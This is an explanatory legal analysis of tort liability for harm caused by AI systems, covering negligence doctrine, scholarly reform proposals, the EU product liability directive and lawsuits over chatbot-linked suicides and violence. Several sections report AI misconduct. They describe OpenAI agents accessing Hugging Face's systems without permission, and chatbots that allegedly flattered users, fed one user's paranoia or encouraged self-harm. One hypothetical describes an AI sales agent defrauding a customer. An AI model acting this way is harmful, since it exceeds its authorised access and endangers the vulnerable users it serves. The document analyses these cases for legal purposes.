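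Proximate cause limits how far liability extends. The jury asks whether the injury was of the same general kind as the foreseeable risk. A claim can fail if the type of injury was unexpected, if it came about through a strange series of events, or if the victim was outside the group the defendant put at risk. The girl's overdose is the kind of harm that makes wrong doses dangerous, so her case easily meets this test. The developer might still argue that the pharmacy's carelessness broke the chain of causation. Herbosch expects that argument to fail in most AI cases, because under American law someone can be negligent by enabling another person's negligence.

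Foreseeability matters less in deciding what damage a developer must pay for. If some physical injury was foreseeable, the developer must generally pay for all of it, even if a rare liver condition made the victim's injury much worse than anyone would have expected. But a claimant who has lost only money, or suffered only distress, usually gets nothing in negligence, however foreseeable the harm. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) gives the example of a company whose carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer. If a person had committed the fraud, the customer could sue that person. But the model is not a legal person, and its developer had no duty to protect the customer from purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan calls this the "remedial black-hole problem".

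### Abungu's case for changing the duty stage

Abungu proposes that, for personal injuries caused by highly autonomous agents, courts keep existing rules on foreseeability where these already favour injured people. At the duty stage, courts would replace detailed factual inquiries with broad categories of foreseeable harm. They would keep the detailed inquiries at the breach and proximate cause stages, so that a developer could still show that it was careful or that the injury was a freak event.

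The change a state would need depends on its present approach to duty:

| Present approach | Abungu's examples | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Courts in effect presume foreseeability | Oregon | None |
| Courts presume a duty but may reject it on policy grounds | Iowa, Nebraska | Reject it only in extraordinary cases, such as a threat to national security |
| Courts examine the facts of each case | New York | Treat a broad category of harm as foreseeable |

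The broad category would include any personal injury that results from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment (acting against its developers' intentions) of the developer's agent. In Abungu's hospital case, an agent wrongly delays a heart patient's surgery and the patient dies. The developer might say that nobody could have anticipated how its planning software would interact with the hospital's data. A judge who took a case-by-case approach might accept this and dismiss the claim. Under Abungu's rule, the family would only have to show that the death fell into the category, and a jury would then decide whether the developer had been careful.

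Abungu focuses on duty because it is a question of law for the judge, who can end a case before a jury hears it. Kentucky moved away from a case-by-case approach in 2013 partly because its judges had dismissed too many claims this way. Abungu thinks juries already treat both sides fairly at the later stages. He would ease the duty test because developers made the abstraction choices that make their agents unpredictable. That reason would also apply to proximate cause, but he doesn't propose changing the test there.

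Legal scholars Gregory Keating and Dilan Esper object to removing foreseeability from duty because people cannot take precautions against what they cannot foresee. Abungu replies that courts would still consider foreseeability later, and that easier access to compensation is worthwhile in itself. He also thinks the change might encourage developers to use more transparent models.

Abungu's category is so broad that foreseeability would rule out almost no claims at the duty stage, because almost any accident involving an agent is a misuse, a misalignment or a malfunction. It might be simpler to drop foreseeability from the duty stage, as Arizona has. The reform may also make less difference than Abungu hopes, since American law already presumes a duty not to put people at risk of physical injury. It would matter most in states where judges still dismiss such claims early. Even there, a family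 whose claim survives would have to prove factual cause, which his proposal does not make easier.

Ramakrishnan notes that, under a California statute, defendants can no longer use an AI system's autonomy as a defence to civil liability. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, so a developer may argue that nobody could have foreseen what the system did.

### Weil's punitive damages and Herbosch's refinements

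Abungu reports that Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposes a broad test of foreseeability at a later stage, proximate cause. Weil would hold a developer liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was a surprise. The two proposals are compatible. Abungu's would get more claims to a jury, and Weil's would make it harder for a developer to win there by stressing how unusual the accident was.

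In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil considers disasters so large that no developer could pay for them. He argues that courts should award punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss, when a smaller accident reveals that a developer was running a much larger risk. Courts usually reserve such awards for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would not require either.

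Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 million, but the developer can ignore most of it because it would go bankrupt first. Suppose there is also a 1 in 100 chance that the same flaw will cause a $1 million accident that the developer survives. To make the developer take the full risk into account, the punitive award after the smaller accident would have to be

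$10 million ÷ 0.01 = $1 billion

Weil's method addresses a gap in deterrence, but a jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. If that estimate were off by a factor of 100, the award would be too. The award in this example is also 1,000 times the victim's loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would rarely be constitutional. The method is therefore more useful as a guide for legislators or insurers than as a rule for trial courts to apply now.

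Herbosch thinks the problem of foreseeability is exaggerated. He blames "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that a new technology needs new law. Negligence requires only that a category of harm be foreseeable, and it is well known that AI systems make errors and roughly what harm those errors can cause. Courts have also long handled uncertainty about causes in medical cases. He concludes that tort law needs specific refinements rather than an overhaul.

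Herbosch's argument about foreseeability assumes that current systems perform specific tasks, so their possible harms are easy to list. That assumption fits a system that reads scans or drives a car better than it fits a general-purpose agent, and he accepts that more autonomous systems could change his conclusion. Harm from a general model's common uses, such as medical advice, is still foreseeable.

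Herbosch's "refinements" are also substantial changes. He thinks, on economic grounds, that developers should be strictly liable for all harm their AI agents cause, except where a deployer made an informed and voluntary choice to accept the risk or where the system greatly benefits people who do not pay for it. He acknowledges that present law falls well short of this. He therefore disagrees with Weil and Abungu more about how much of the existing law would have to change than about how much developers should pay.

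### The case against wider liability

In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), Cardozo refused to make accountants liable to everyone who had relied on a careless audit. He feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". A model with hundreds of millions of users raises the same concern, because one flaw could produce thousands of claims of different kinds over many years. The concern is greatest for financial losses, which can spread from one business to the next. Physical injuries are easier to count, which is one reason Abungu limits his proposal to them.

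Liability can also drive useful products off the market. In the 1980s, several American vaccine makers stopped production because of lawsuits, and in 1986 Congress created a fund that compensates injured children without proof of fault. Vaccines were especially vulnerable because they also protect people who never pay for them, so their makers bore the cost of injuries but were paid for only part of the benefit. The same can be true of some AI products, such as a model that finds security flaws, which helps everyone who uses the repaired software although only the developer's customers pay for it. The case for protecting developers from lawsuits is much weaker for a chatbot that keeps lonely people talking.

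Abungu answers that his reform covers few cases and that careful developers could still win at the breach stage. But defending a case to that stage can cost millions of dollars, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one.

Finally, adults may choose to take risks. Someone who reads a clear warning, ignores it and lets an agent manage his savings has a weaker claim than someone who had no idea of the danger. But the choice must be informed, and users often cannot judge the risk when a model sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong. The choice also binds only the person who made it, so this argument does not apply to the girl in the pharmacy case, who made no such choice.

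### When a model counts as a defective product

A claimant can avoid some of these difficulties by suing over the product instead of the developer's conduct. American product liability traditionally applies to tangible goods, and a model that runs on the developer's computers and answers questions for a monthly fee looks more like a service. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product, although one federal trial court has allowed a product claim over a chatbot to proceed. Herbosch expects courts to treat AI agents as products for the usual reasons: the maker created the risk and profited from it, and victims would struggle to trace the fault to its source.

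A manufacturing defect, one of three kinds of defect the law recognises, is a departure from a product's intended design, such as a crack in a bottle. Liability for it is strict. Herbosch suggests that courts could treat faulty training data in the same way, but someone would first have to establish what the intended design was. That would be easier if the developer had strict written standards for its data than if it had none, which gives developers a reason not to write them.

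Design defects affect every copy of a product, and courts use two tests to identify them. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary, reasonable consumer would expect. This test can work for opaque models because a parent does not need to understand a neural network to expect that a pharmacy's AI assistant won't recommend an adult dose for a child. It is less useful where people have no settled expectations about, for example, how often an agent should make mistakes while managing a hospital's schedule. Developers can also lower consumers' expectations by publicising their models' faults.

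The risk-utility test weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. Under the version in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". The test is close to negligence, and Herbosch compares it to the Hand formula.

A product can also be defective because it lacks adequate warnings or instructions about foreseeable risks. The warning should reach whoever can act on it. The maker of a medical device may sometimes warn the doctor instead of the patient, and the developer in the pharmacy case might similarly argue that it had warned the pharmacy. That argument would be good if the warning included the error rate for children's doses and advice to send such questions to a pharmacist. A notice at the bottom of the screen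 that AI can make mistakes is much weaker, because it does not mention that the assistant may recommend a dose without asking the patient's age. Herbosch also points out that people who see too many warnings stop paying attention to them.

### Proving a safer design for an unreadable model

The risk-utility test does not require someone injured by an opaque model to explain why the model gave its answer. The claimant must identify a different design, show that it would have reduced a foreseeable risk at a reasonable cost, and show that the original was not reasonably safe without it. The claimant must also prove that the defect caused the injury.

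The alternative could be another model, different training data or extra safeguards around the same model. Herbosch also includes better interfaces for human oversight, and products without AI if they offer much the same advantages. Changes around the model will usually be easiest to prove, because nobody knows exactly what different training would have done until somebody trains the model again, which can cost millions of dollars. In a few days, by contrast, an expert could build and test a filter that stops the assistant from recommending a dose until it has the child's age and weight.

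Suppose the expert asks both versions the same 10,000 questions about children's medicines. The original gives a dangerous dose 30 times and the filtered version does so 3 times, but the filter blocks 200 answers that would have been safe. The jury has to weigh 27 fewer dangerous answers against 200 parents who need to call a pharmacist. Most juries would probably prefer the filter, but they might not if it blocked 5,000 safe answers.

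In a harder case that Herbosch raises, the victim of a self-driving car crash might have to show that the developer should have anticipated and tested for that particular scenario, even though there are too many possible scenarios to test them all. As with the Uber crash, a court should ask whether a reasonable set of tests would have covered scenarios like the victim's.

The claimant also needs access to the model. Outsiders can question a public chatbot, but they can't see many of its safeguards, and the developer may have replaced the version that caused the injury. American courts can order a defendant to hand over evidence, though the process is slow and expensive. The most useful evidence may be a safer version that the developer had built but decided not to release.

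### Ramakrishnan's comparison of the regimes

Many legal scholars think negligence is a poor fit for AI and would replace it, wholly or partly, with product liability, vicarious liability or strict liability. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence suits foundation models, the general-purpose models behind today's chatbots and agents, because it is flexible and they can do so many different things.

Product liability may not apply if nobody sold or distributed a product commercially. It could therefore fail to cover harm from models a company uses only internally, from stolen model weights and from many free releases. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is an example, since OpenAI was testing its models and had not sold them. Ramakrishnan also worries that product liability focuses juries on the finished product and its consumers. With AI, the developer's procedures may matter just as much,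 and the victims may never have used the model.

Vicarious liability would treat a developer like an employer who is liable for an employee's wrongs. This could fill the gap in the case of the fraudulent sales agent, but Ramakrishnan finds serious conceptual difficulties in applying it to foundation models. For example, an employer is liable for an employee's careless driving because the employee drove worse than a reasonable person would. A court would need a similar standard to call a model careless. If the standard were a competent human, a medical model that made half as many mistakes as doctors could still count as careless each time it made an error that a doctor would have avoided. A standard based on the best available model might change every month.

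He would instead extend negligence in two ways. First, developers would have a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts (deliberate wrongs such as fraud or assault) if a person did them. This duty would cover the defrauded customer, but it would cover Hugging Face only if a court extended it from releases to internal tests. Second, if a model clearly malfunctions, for instance by encouraging a child to commit suicide, the jury could infer carelessness from the malfunction alone. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

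The second change would help with opacity more than the proposals about foreseeability. Courts already allow a similar inference when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, because barrels do not usually fall unless someone has been careless. The comparison is imperfect, since even carefully built models sometimes fail badly. But the developer has the test results, and requiring it to produce them is fairer than expecting a bereaved family to find them. Ramakrishnan thinks most such families would find enough evidence anyway, and that the real benefit would be cheaper lawsuits and better settlements.

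He does not think tort law is enough on its own, because no change to the liability rules can adequately deal with developers' incentive not to look for new risks or disclose them. He therefore wants regulators or neutral experts to check developers' work before harm occurs.

### Strict liability for frontier AI

Strict liability for harm caused by frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, would affect whether developers release a model at all. Under negligence, a developer that takes every reasonable precaution pays nothing for the harm that remains. Suppose such a developer expects to earn $3 million from a model that will cause $5 million of harm despite all reasonable care. It would release the model under negligence but not under strict liability.

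The same example shows the main drawback of strict liability. If the model also brings $10 million of benefits to people who pay nothing for them, releasing it does more good than harm, but strict liability would still stop the developer. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because it lets a jury take such benefits into account. He particularly worries that strict liability would discourage developers from making powerful abilities widely available. Herbosch's exception for products with large outside benefits addresses the same problem, but someone would have to decide which products qualify, and developers would claim that theirs do.

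Weil argues that courts could impose strict liability by treating the development and release of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. Under the Restatement (Third), such an activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Chatbot use is common, but only a few companies train frontier models. The risk requirement is harder to meet because experts disagree widely about how dangerous frontier models are, whereas explosives have a long record of accidents. This requirement also brings foreseeability back into a form of liability that was meant to apply regardless of fault.

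Strict liability would still require victims to show that a model caused their injury, and it could not make a bankrupt company pay. The case for it is strongest for severe physical harm from highly autonomous systems, where victims have little control and the developer knows much more than anyone else. For everyday chatbot mistakes, negligence law combined with Ramakrishnan's inference from malfunctions would give injured people much of the same help, with less risk of driving useful products off the market.

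### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) explicitly includes software in its definition of a product. It replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that companies place on the EU market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone develops or supplies it commercially.

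Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, or the loss of non-professional data. They do not need to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider reasonably foreseeable uses and any ability the product has to keep learning after release. Foreseeability therefore still matters, but it applies to how people would use the product rather than to whether the developer could have predicted the accident.

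If the pharmacy case happened in Europe, the pharmacy could count as a manufacturer because it put its name on the assistant, and the developer could be liable for a defective component. The girl could seek full compensation from either. Neither company could limit its liability to her by contract. The father's mistake would not reduce her compensation, because the directive allows a reduction only when the injured person, or someone they are responsible for, is at fault.

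Many claims about chatbots could depend on whether bad advice can make a product defective. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer might argue that the same reasoning applies when a chatbot gives a wrong dose. The better view is that the new directive covers the software that produced the advice, but no court has yet ruled on this.

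The directive helps claimants obtain evidence. Once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and it can require the defendant to present the evidence in a form people can easily understand, which a developer could not do by handing over billions of weights.

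Claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but a court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

If there is a defect and the damage is of a kind that typically results from it, the court must also presume causation. Another presumption, which seems especially suited to opaque models, applies when technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or a causal link, and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. They help the girl a good deal because an adult dose for a child looks like an obvious malfunction, and her lawyers would not have to explain how the model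 arrived at it.

A developer can escape liability through the development-risk defence if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is objective, so a company cannot rely on its own failure to look. A flaw that nobody can explain may still be discoverable, in which case the defence does not apply. For example, if a model recommends dangerous doses for children, a developer could discover this by asking it about them, even if nobody could explain the error. For products that remain under the manufacturer's control, the relevant knowledge includes what people learned after release, which matters for models that developers keep updating.

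EU countries must turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands the furthest along. Seven, including France and Ireland, had taken early steps, and Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Delay matters to victims because a directive alone gives them no rights against a private company. Until their country acts, they must rely on its older law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

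The rules will also vary by country. Finland will continue to exclude the development-risk defence, as the directive permits, while Germany will keep it for most products. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make it easier to qualify for the presumptions in complex cases. The directive does not expressly allow this wording, and courts may have to decide whether it is lawful.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have made it easier to prove that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the European Parliament argued in October 2026 over whether to bring it back. Socialist and Green members want AI companies to answer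 for harm as other manufacturers do. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full set of rules in the AI Act, its main law on AI.

The AI Act regulates companies but does not generally give injured people a right to compensation, so it only partly answers the Socialists and Greens. The new product rules answer them for most physical injuries, but do not cover businesses, purely financial losses or accidents before a product reaches the market. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents with AI agents have drawn attention to that last gap. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, wants a liability law that also covers testing and development. A European company in Hugging Face's position would currently have to rely on national negligence law, without the directive's presumptions.

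## What injury lawsuits have shown so far

No American jury appears to have decided whether a chatbot's developer is liable for a death or a physical injury. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* described relatives who were still finding out whether the law could hold the company responsible. Judges have ruled on early motions and some companies have settled, but most of the record consists of disputed allegations.

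An early ruling that lets a lawsuit proceed does not mean the plaintiff has proved anything, though people often read it that way. When a company asks a judge to dismiss a case, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether they would justify a remedy. The court papers are still useful because each side has to commit to a description of the harm and of what the developer knew.

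The lawsuit that has come closest to a final decision is a defamation suit against OpenAI by Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that someone had accused Walters of embezzlement. In May 2025, a state judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* attributes the result partly to OpenAI's guardrails. The judge also relied on the company's warnings about errors and on the journalist's not having believed the story. This kind of harm was foreseeable, because it was well known that chatbots invent things, but Walters lost partly because he offered no evidence of what a more careful developer would have done.

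### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a companion app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google, where the founders had worked. She alleged that the danger was known before the app existed. According to her complaint, Google's researchers had warned that people would attribute human qualities to such chatbots and trust them too much, and the founders left because Google thought releasing one to the public was too risky.

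The defendants argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words and that the app was not a product. They relied more on the free speech argument than on the claim that they could not have foreseen the harm.

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She found that Garcia had alleged enough to establish a duty of care, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the company was in a position to control. Florida law requires only a general zone of risk at this stage, so she did not have to consider whether anyone could have predicted this boy's death. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. That early in the case, she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

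The line between design and ideas will be hard to draw. Making a character affectionate is a design decision, but users experience it only as words. The companies settled in January 2026, according to Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026), so Judge Conway never had to decide the question. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because it wants to avoid the publicity of a trial, and outsiders usually can't tell which. No court decided what the founders had known or whether a different design would have saved Sewell.

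### Raine v. OpenAI and the misuse defence

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. In Edelson PC's complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2025), his parents allege that his death was "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". The choices they list include a memory that stored intimate details, human-like displays of empathy, flattery, and constant encouragement to keep talking. They allege that OpenAI's executives knew these features would endanger minors without safeguards, and that the company cut short safety testing of GPT-4o under competitive pressure.

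They also allege in the complaint that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm and that nothing stopped the conversations. If that is true, the company had information about the danger to Adam in particular as well as to teenagers in general. In October 2025 the family added an allegation that OpenAI had relaxed its rules on conversations about suicide before Adam died.

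OpenAI denied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claim that the chatbot told Adam more than 100 times to seek help. The company also said he had told ChatGPT about serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, that began several years before he first used it. It also pleaded misuse, citing terms that barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred all users from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards.

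The misuse defence is a weak argument that a harm was unforeseeable, because a company that writes a rule against a use has already thought of that use. The rule could still affect how a jury divides the blame, although jurors would expect less of a distressed 16-year-old than of an adult.

The 100 referrals could help OpenAI as evidence of care, since a safeguard worked at least some of the time, but they could also help the Raines as evidence that the software repeatedly detected a crisis while the conversations carried on. To weigh the referrals, a jury would need to know what else ChatGPT wrote to Adam. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Because the post came after Adam's death, his parents will want to find out when the company's staff first knew about the problem.

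OpenAI's better argument is about causation. In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian expects claims like this one to depend on California's test of whether the company's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the death. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to that test, but they do not make the harm less foreseeable, because the safeguards are meant to protect users who already have such thoughts.

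### The California cases become one proceeding

In February 2026, San Francisco judge Stephen Murphy joined the Raine case with eleven others as proceeding 5431, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. OpenAI supported the move, while the Raines and one other plaintiff opposed it (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). The order also paused the cases until a judge took charge of them all.

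The lawyers who asked for coordination argued that their cases involved the same defendants and the same version of ChatGPT. In each case, they alleged that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without reasonable testing and failed to warn people about it. Coordination should let them gather evidence once about what OpenAI knew, but each family will still have to prove what caused its own loss.

The evidence plaintiffs can cite also depends on when the injury occurred. Adam Raine died about two weeks before OpenAI released the sycophantic update of April 2025. Families whose relatives died that summer can cite the company's published account of what went wrong with the update, but the Raines have to rely on earlier evidence.

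Progress has been slow. Judge Ethan Schulman did not approve the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers until August 2026, almost a year after the Raines sued (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). According to Bernard and Hendrix, lawyers filed four more private suits in San Francisco in October and expect them to join the proceeding.

One of these suits reverses the usual argument about foreseeability. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents his family, says he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. The family alleges that ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into philosophical discussions that convinced him life was suffering. His father told KQED that the words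 "eudaimonia" (the ancient Greek idea of a good life) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions.

If these facts are right, OpenAI cannot point to earlier risk factors as it did with Adam Raine. But the family may find it harder to show that the danger was foreseeable, since a conversation about Greek ethics contains few of the phrases that safety filters look for. It may do better to argue that OpenAI should have foreseen what such discussions can do to teenagers in general.

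### A killing in Connecticut and two lawsuits

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Fortune (2025) reported that Adams's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in a California state court, and this case is now part of proceeding 5431. Soelberg's own estate sued OpenAI in federal court. Both suits allege that ChatGPT fed his paranoia and turned it against his mother. The federal complaint also alleges that OpenAI knew the risks to mentally ill users and "rushed through or ignored" its safety procedures before it launched GPT-4o.

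OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause that case because it overlapped with the one in state court. On 13 April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused, ruling only that the two cases could run at the same time. He made no finding against the company, though headlines such as Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* may suggest one.

One of his reasons bears on foreseeability. He wrote that a failure-to-warn claim depends on what the defendant knew, or should have known, about the risk. The risk that Soelberg would hurt himself might differ from the risk that he would hurt his mother, so the same conversations could make one death foreseeable and leave the other open to dispute.

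If other judges take this view, evidence about chatbots and suicide will not be enough for a plaintiff whose relative was killed by someone else. In 2025 there was some evidence about chatbots and violence towards others, but less than about suicide. In 2023 a British court had jailed a man who took a crossbow to Windsor Castle to kill the Queen. A companion chatbot had encouraged his plan.

### What OpenAI could know about a gunman

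In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. One victim's widow alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI responded in September 2026 that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, and it also invoked the First Amendment, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October the widow told the court that free speech protections do not cover OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Reese Gourley, who survived the shooting, has filed a separate lawsuit, according to *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026).

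OpenAI's defence is reasonable if the complaint is that it failed to call the police. Suppose 10 of its 800 million weekly users are planning an attack, and its software flags 9 of them but also wrongly flags one in every 100,000 other users. It would flag about 8,000 innocent people, or nearly 900 for each attacker it caught. OpenAI could foresee that some user would turn violent but have no good way to tell which one.

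The same defence is weak against a claim about design. If the widow can prove that ChatGPT gave practical help that a reasonable filter would have blocked, it hardly matters that OpenAI did not know who was asking, because a filter can refuse the same request from everybody.

The defence is also weaker if staff had already flagged the user. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI has said that in June 2025 it banned an account belonging to the shooter but decided the case did not meet its standard for alerting the police. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) describes suits in which victims and their families allege that officials in charge of public relations overrode the safety team's recommendation to refer the account to the authorities. OpenAI disputes this.

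In December 2026 OpenAI asked federal courts to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that the company argued it does not have the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens "a readily identifiable person". California's highest court recognised that duty in *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), after a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman and then did so. OpenAI's argument has some merit, because a therapist knows the patient and is professionally trained to judge such threats. The best reason not to impose a similar duty on a chatbot company is the problem of false alarms, but that problem is much smaller once employees have reviewed an account and banned it.

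OpenAI also said that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Like the referrals in the Raine case, these figures suggest both that the safeguards were working and that the company had plenty of warning. Days earlier, a judge had refused to keep the conversations under a blanket seal, so outsiders may be able to check which interpretation is fairer.

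### The suit over OpenAI's agents

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued the company that September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the suit relies on California's computer crime law, which forbids accessing a computer system "knowingly and without permission" or causing such access. LASST also cites the California statute that rules out an AI system's autonomy as a defence. Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026) reports that LASST wants the court to prevent a repeat. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

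LASST must still prove knowledge, which is harder than proving foreseeability. Given the earlier warnings, OpenAI could have foreseen a break-in somewhere, but its disclosures do not show that anyone knew at the time that the models were inside Hugging Face's systems. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were "running amok", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. A court would have to decide whether that knowledge amounts to knowingly causing the access. LASST was not the victim of the hack, so it may also have to show that it is entitled to sue. California has since brought its own case, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*.

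### How a jury divided the blame for a Tesla crash

We have to look at car cases for an example of a jury weighing a user's mistakes against a company's. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

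In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the driver, McGee, admitted that he had been careless. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame because he had taken his eyes off the road and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The plaintiffs answered that Tesla knew drivers trusted Autopilot too much, and that it let them use the system on roads it was not designed for. In 2017, after an earlier death, federal safety investigators had recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to suitable conditions.

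In August 2025 the jury found that the car's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to give adequate warnings. It assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla.

| | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for all the plaintiffs' losses | | $129 million |
| McGee's share | 67% × $129 million | $86.43 million |
| Tesla's share | 33% × $129 million | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | | $200 million |
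| Total owed by Tesla | $42.57 million + $200 million | $242.57 million |

Tesla did not have to pay the share assigned to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs. The punitive damages were for Tesla's own conduct, so the jury did not divide them. They make up more than 80% of what Tesla owes. If the jury had put Tesla's share of the fault at 10% and awarded the same punitive damages, the company would still have owed $212.9 million. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, which left Tesla to seek relief from an appeals court.

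The verdict suggests that a user's misuse may reduce what a developer pays without defeating the claim, particularly if the developer could have foreseen the misuse. It also shows that plaintiffs can win without explaining how a neural network works. Part of the case against Tesla was about where it let drivers turn Autopilot on, which ordinary software can control.

The comparison with chatbots has limits. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had done nothing wrong. If McGee had been injured and sued Tesla himself, Florida's present rule would bar him from recovering damages because he was more than half to blame, while California would only reduce his award. A chatbot user's family may therefore face a harder case than a bystander's, depending on the state. Causation was also easier to prove than in a suicide case, where no comparable record exists of why the person ended their life.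 The car's computer had recorded data about the crash, which an expert for the plaintiffs recovered after Tesla said it could not find the data.

### The verdicts against Meta and YouTube

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google's YouTube had designed their platforms negligently, and that this was a substantial factor in a young woman's mental health problems. She had used Instagram and YouTube since childhood. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation, assigning 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, and another $3 million in punitive damages. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, but in a consumer protection case brought by the state rather than a personal injury lawsuit. Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reported in May that thousands more claims were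 pending in federal court.

The Los Angeles verdict is encouraging for people suing AI developers because the jury blamed a product's design for psychological harm even though the plaintiff had other troubles in her life. OpenAI cites Adam Raine's history in its defense, and a jury might likewise decide that that history does not excuse the company.

However, a jury's verdict does not bind other courts, and this one concerned features such as endless feeds and autoplaying videos, which lawyers could criticise without objecting to any particular post. In a chatbot case, the alleged defect usually appears in the chatbot's words, so the speech defence that Judge Conway left open in *Garcia* is likely to matter more.

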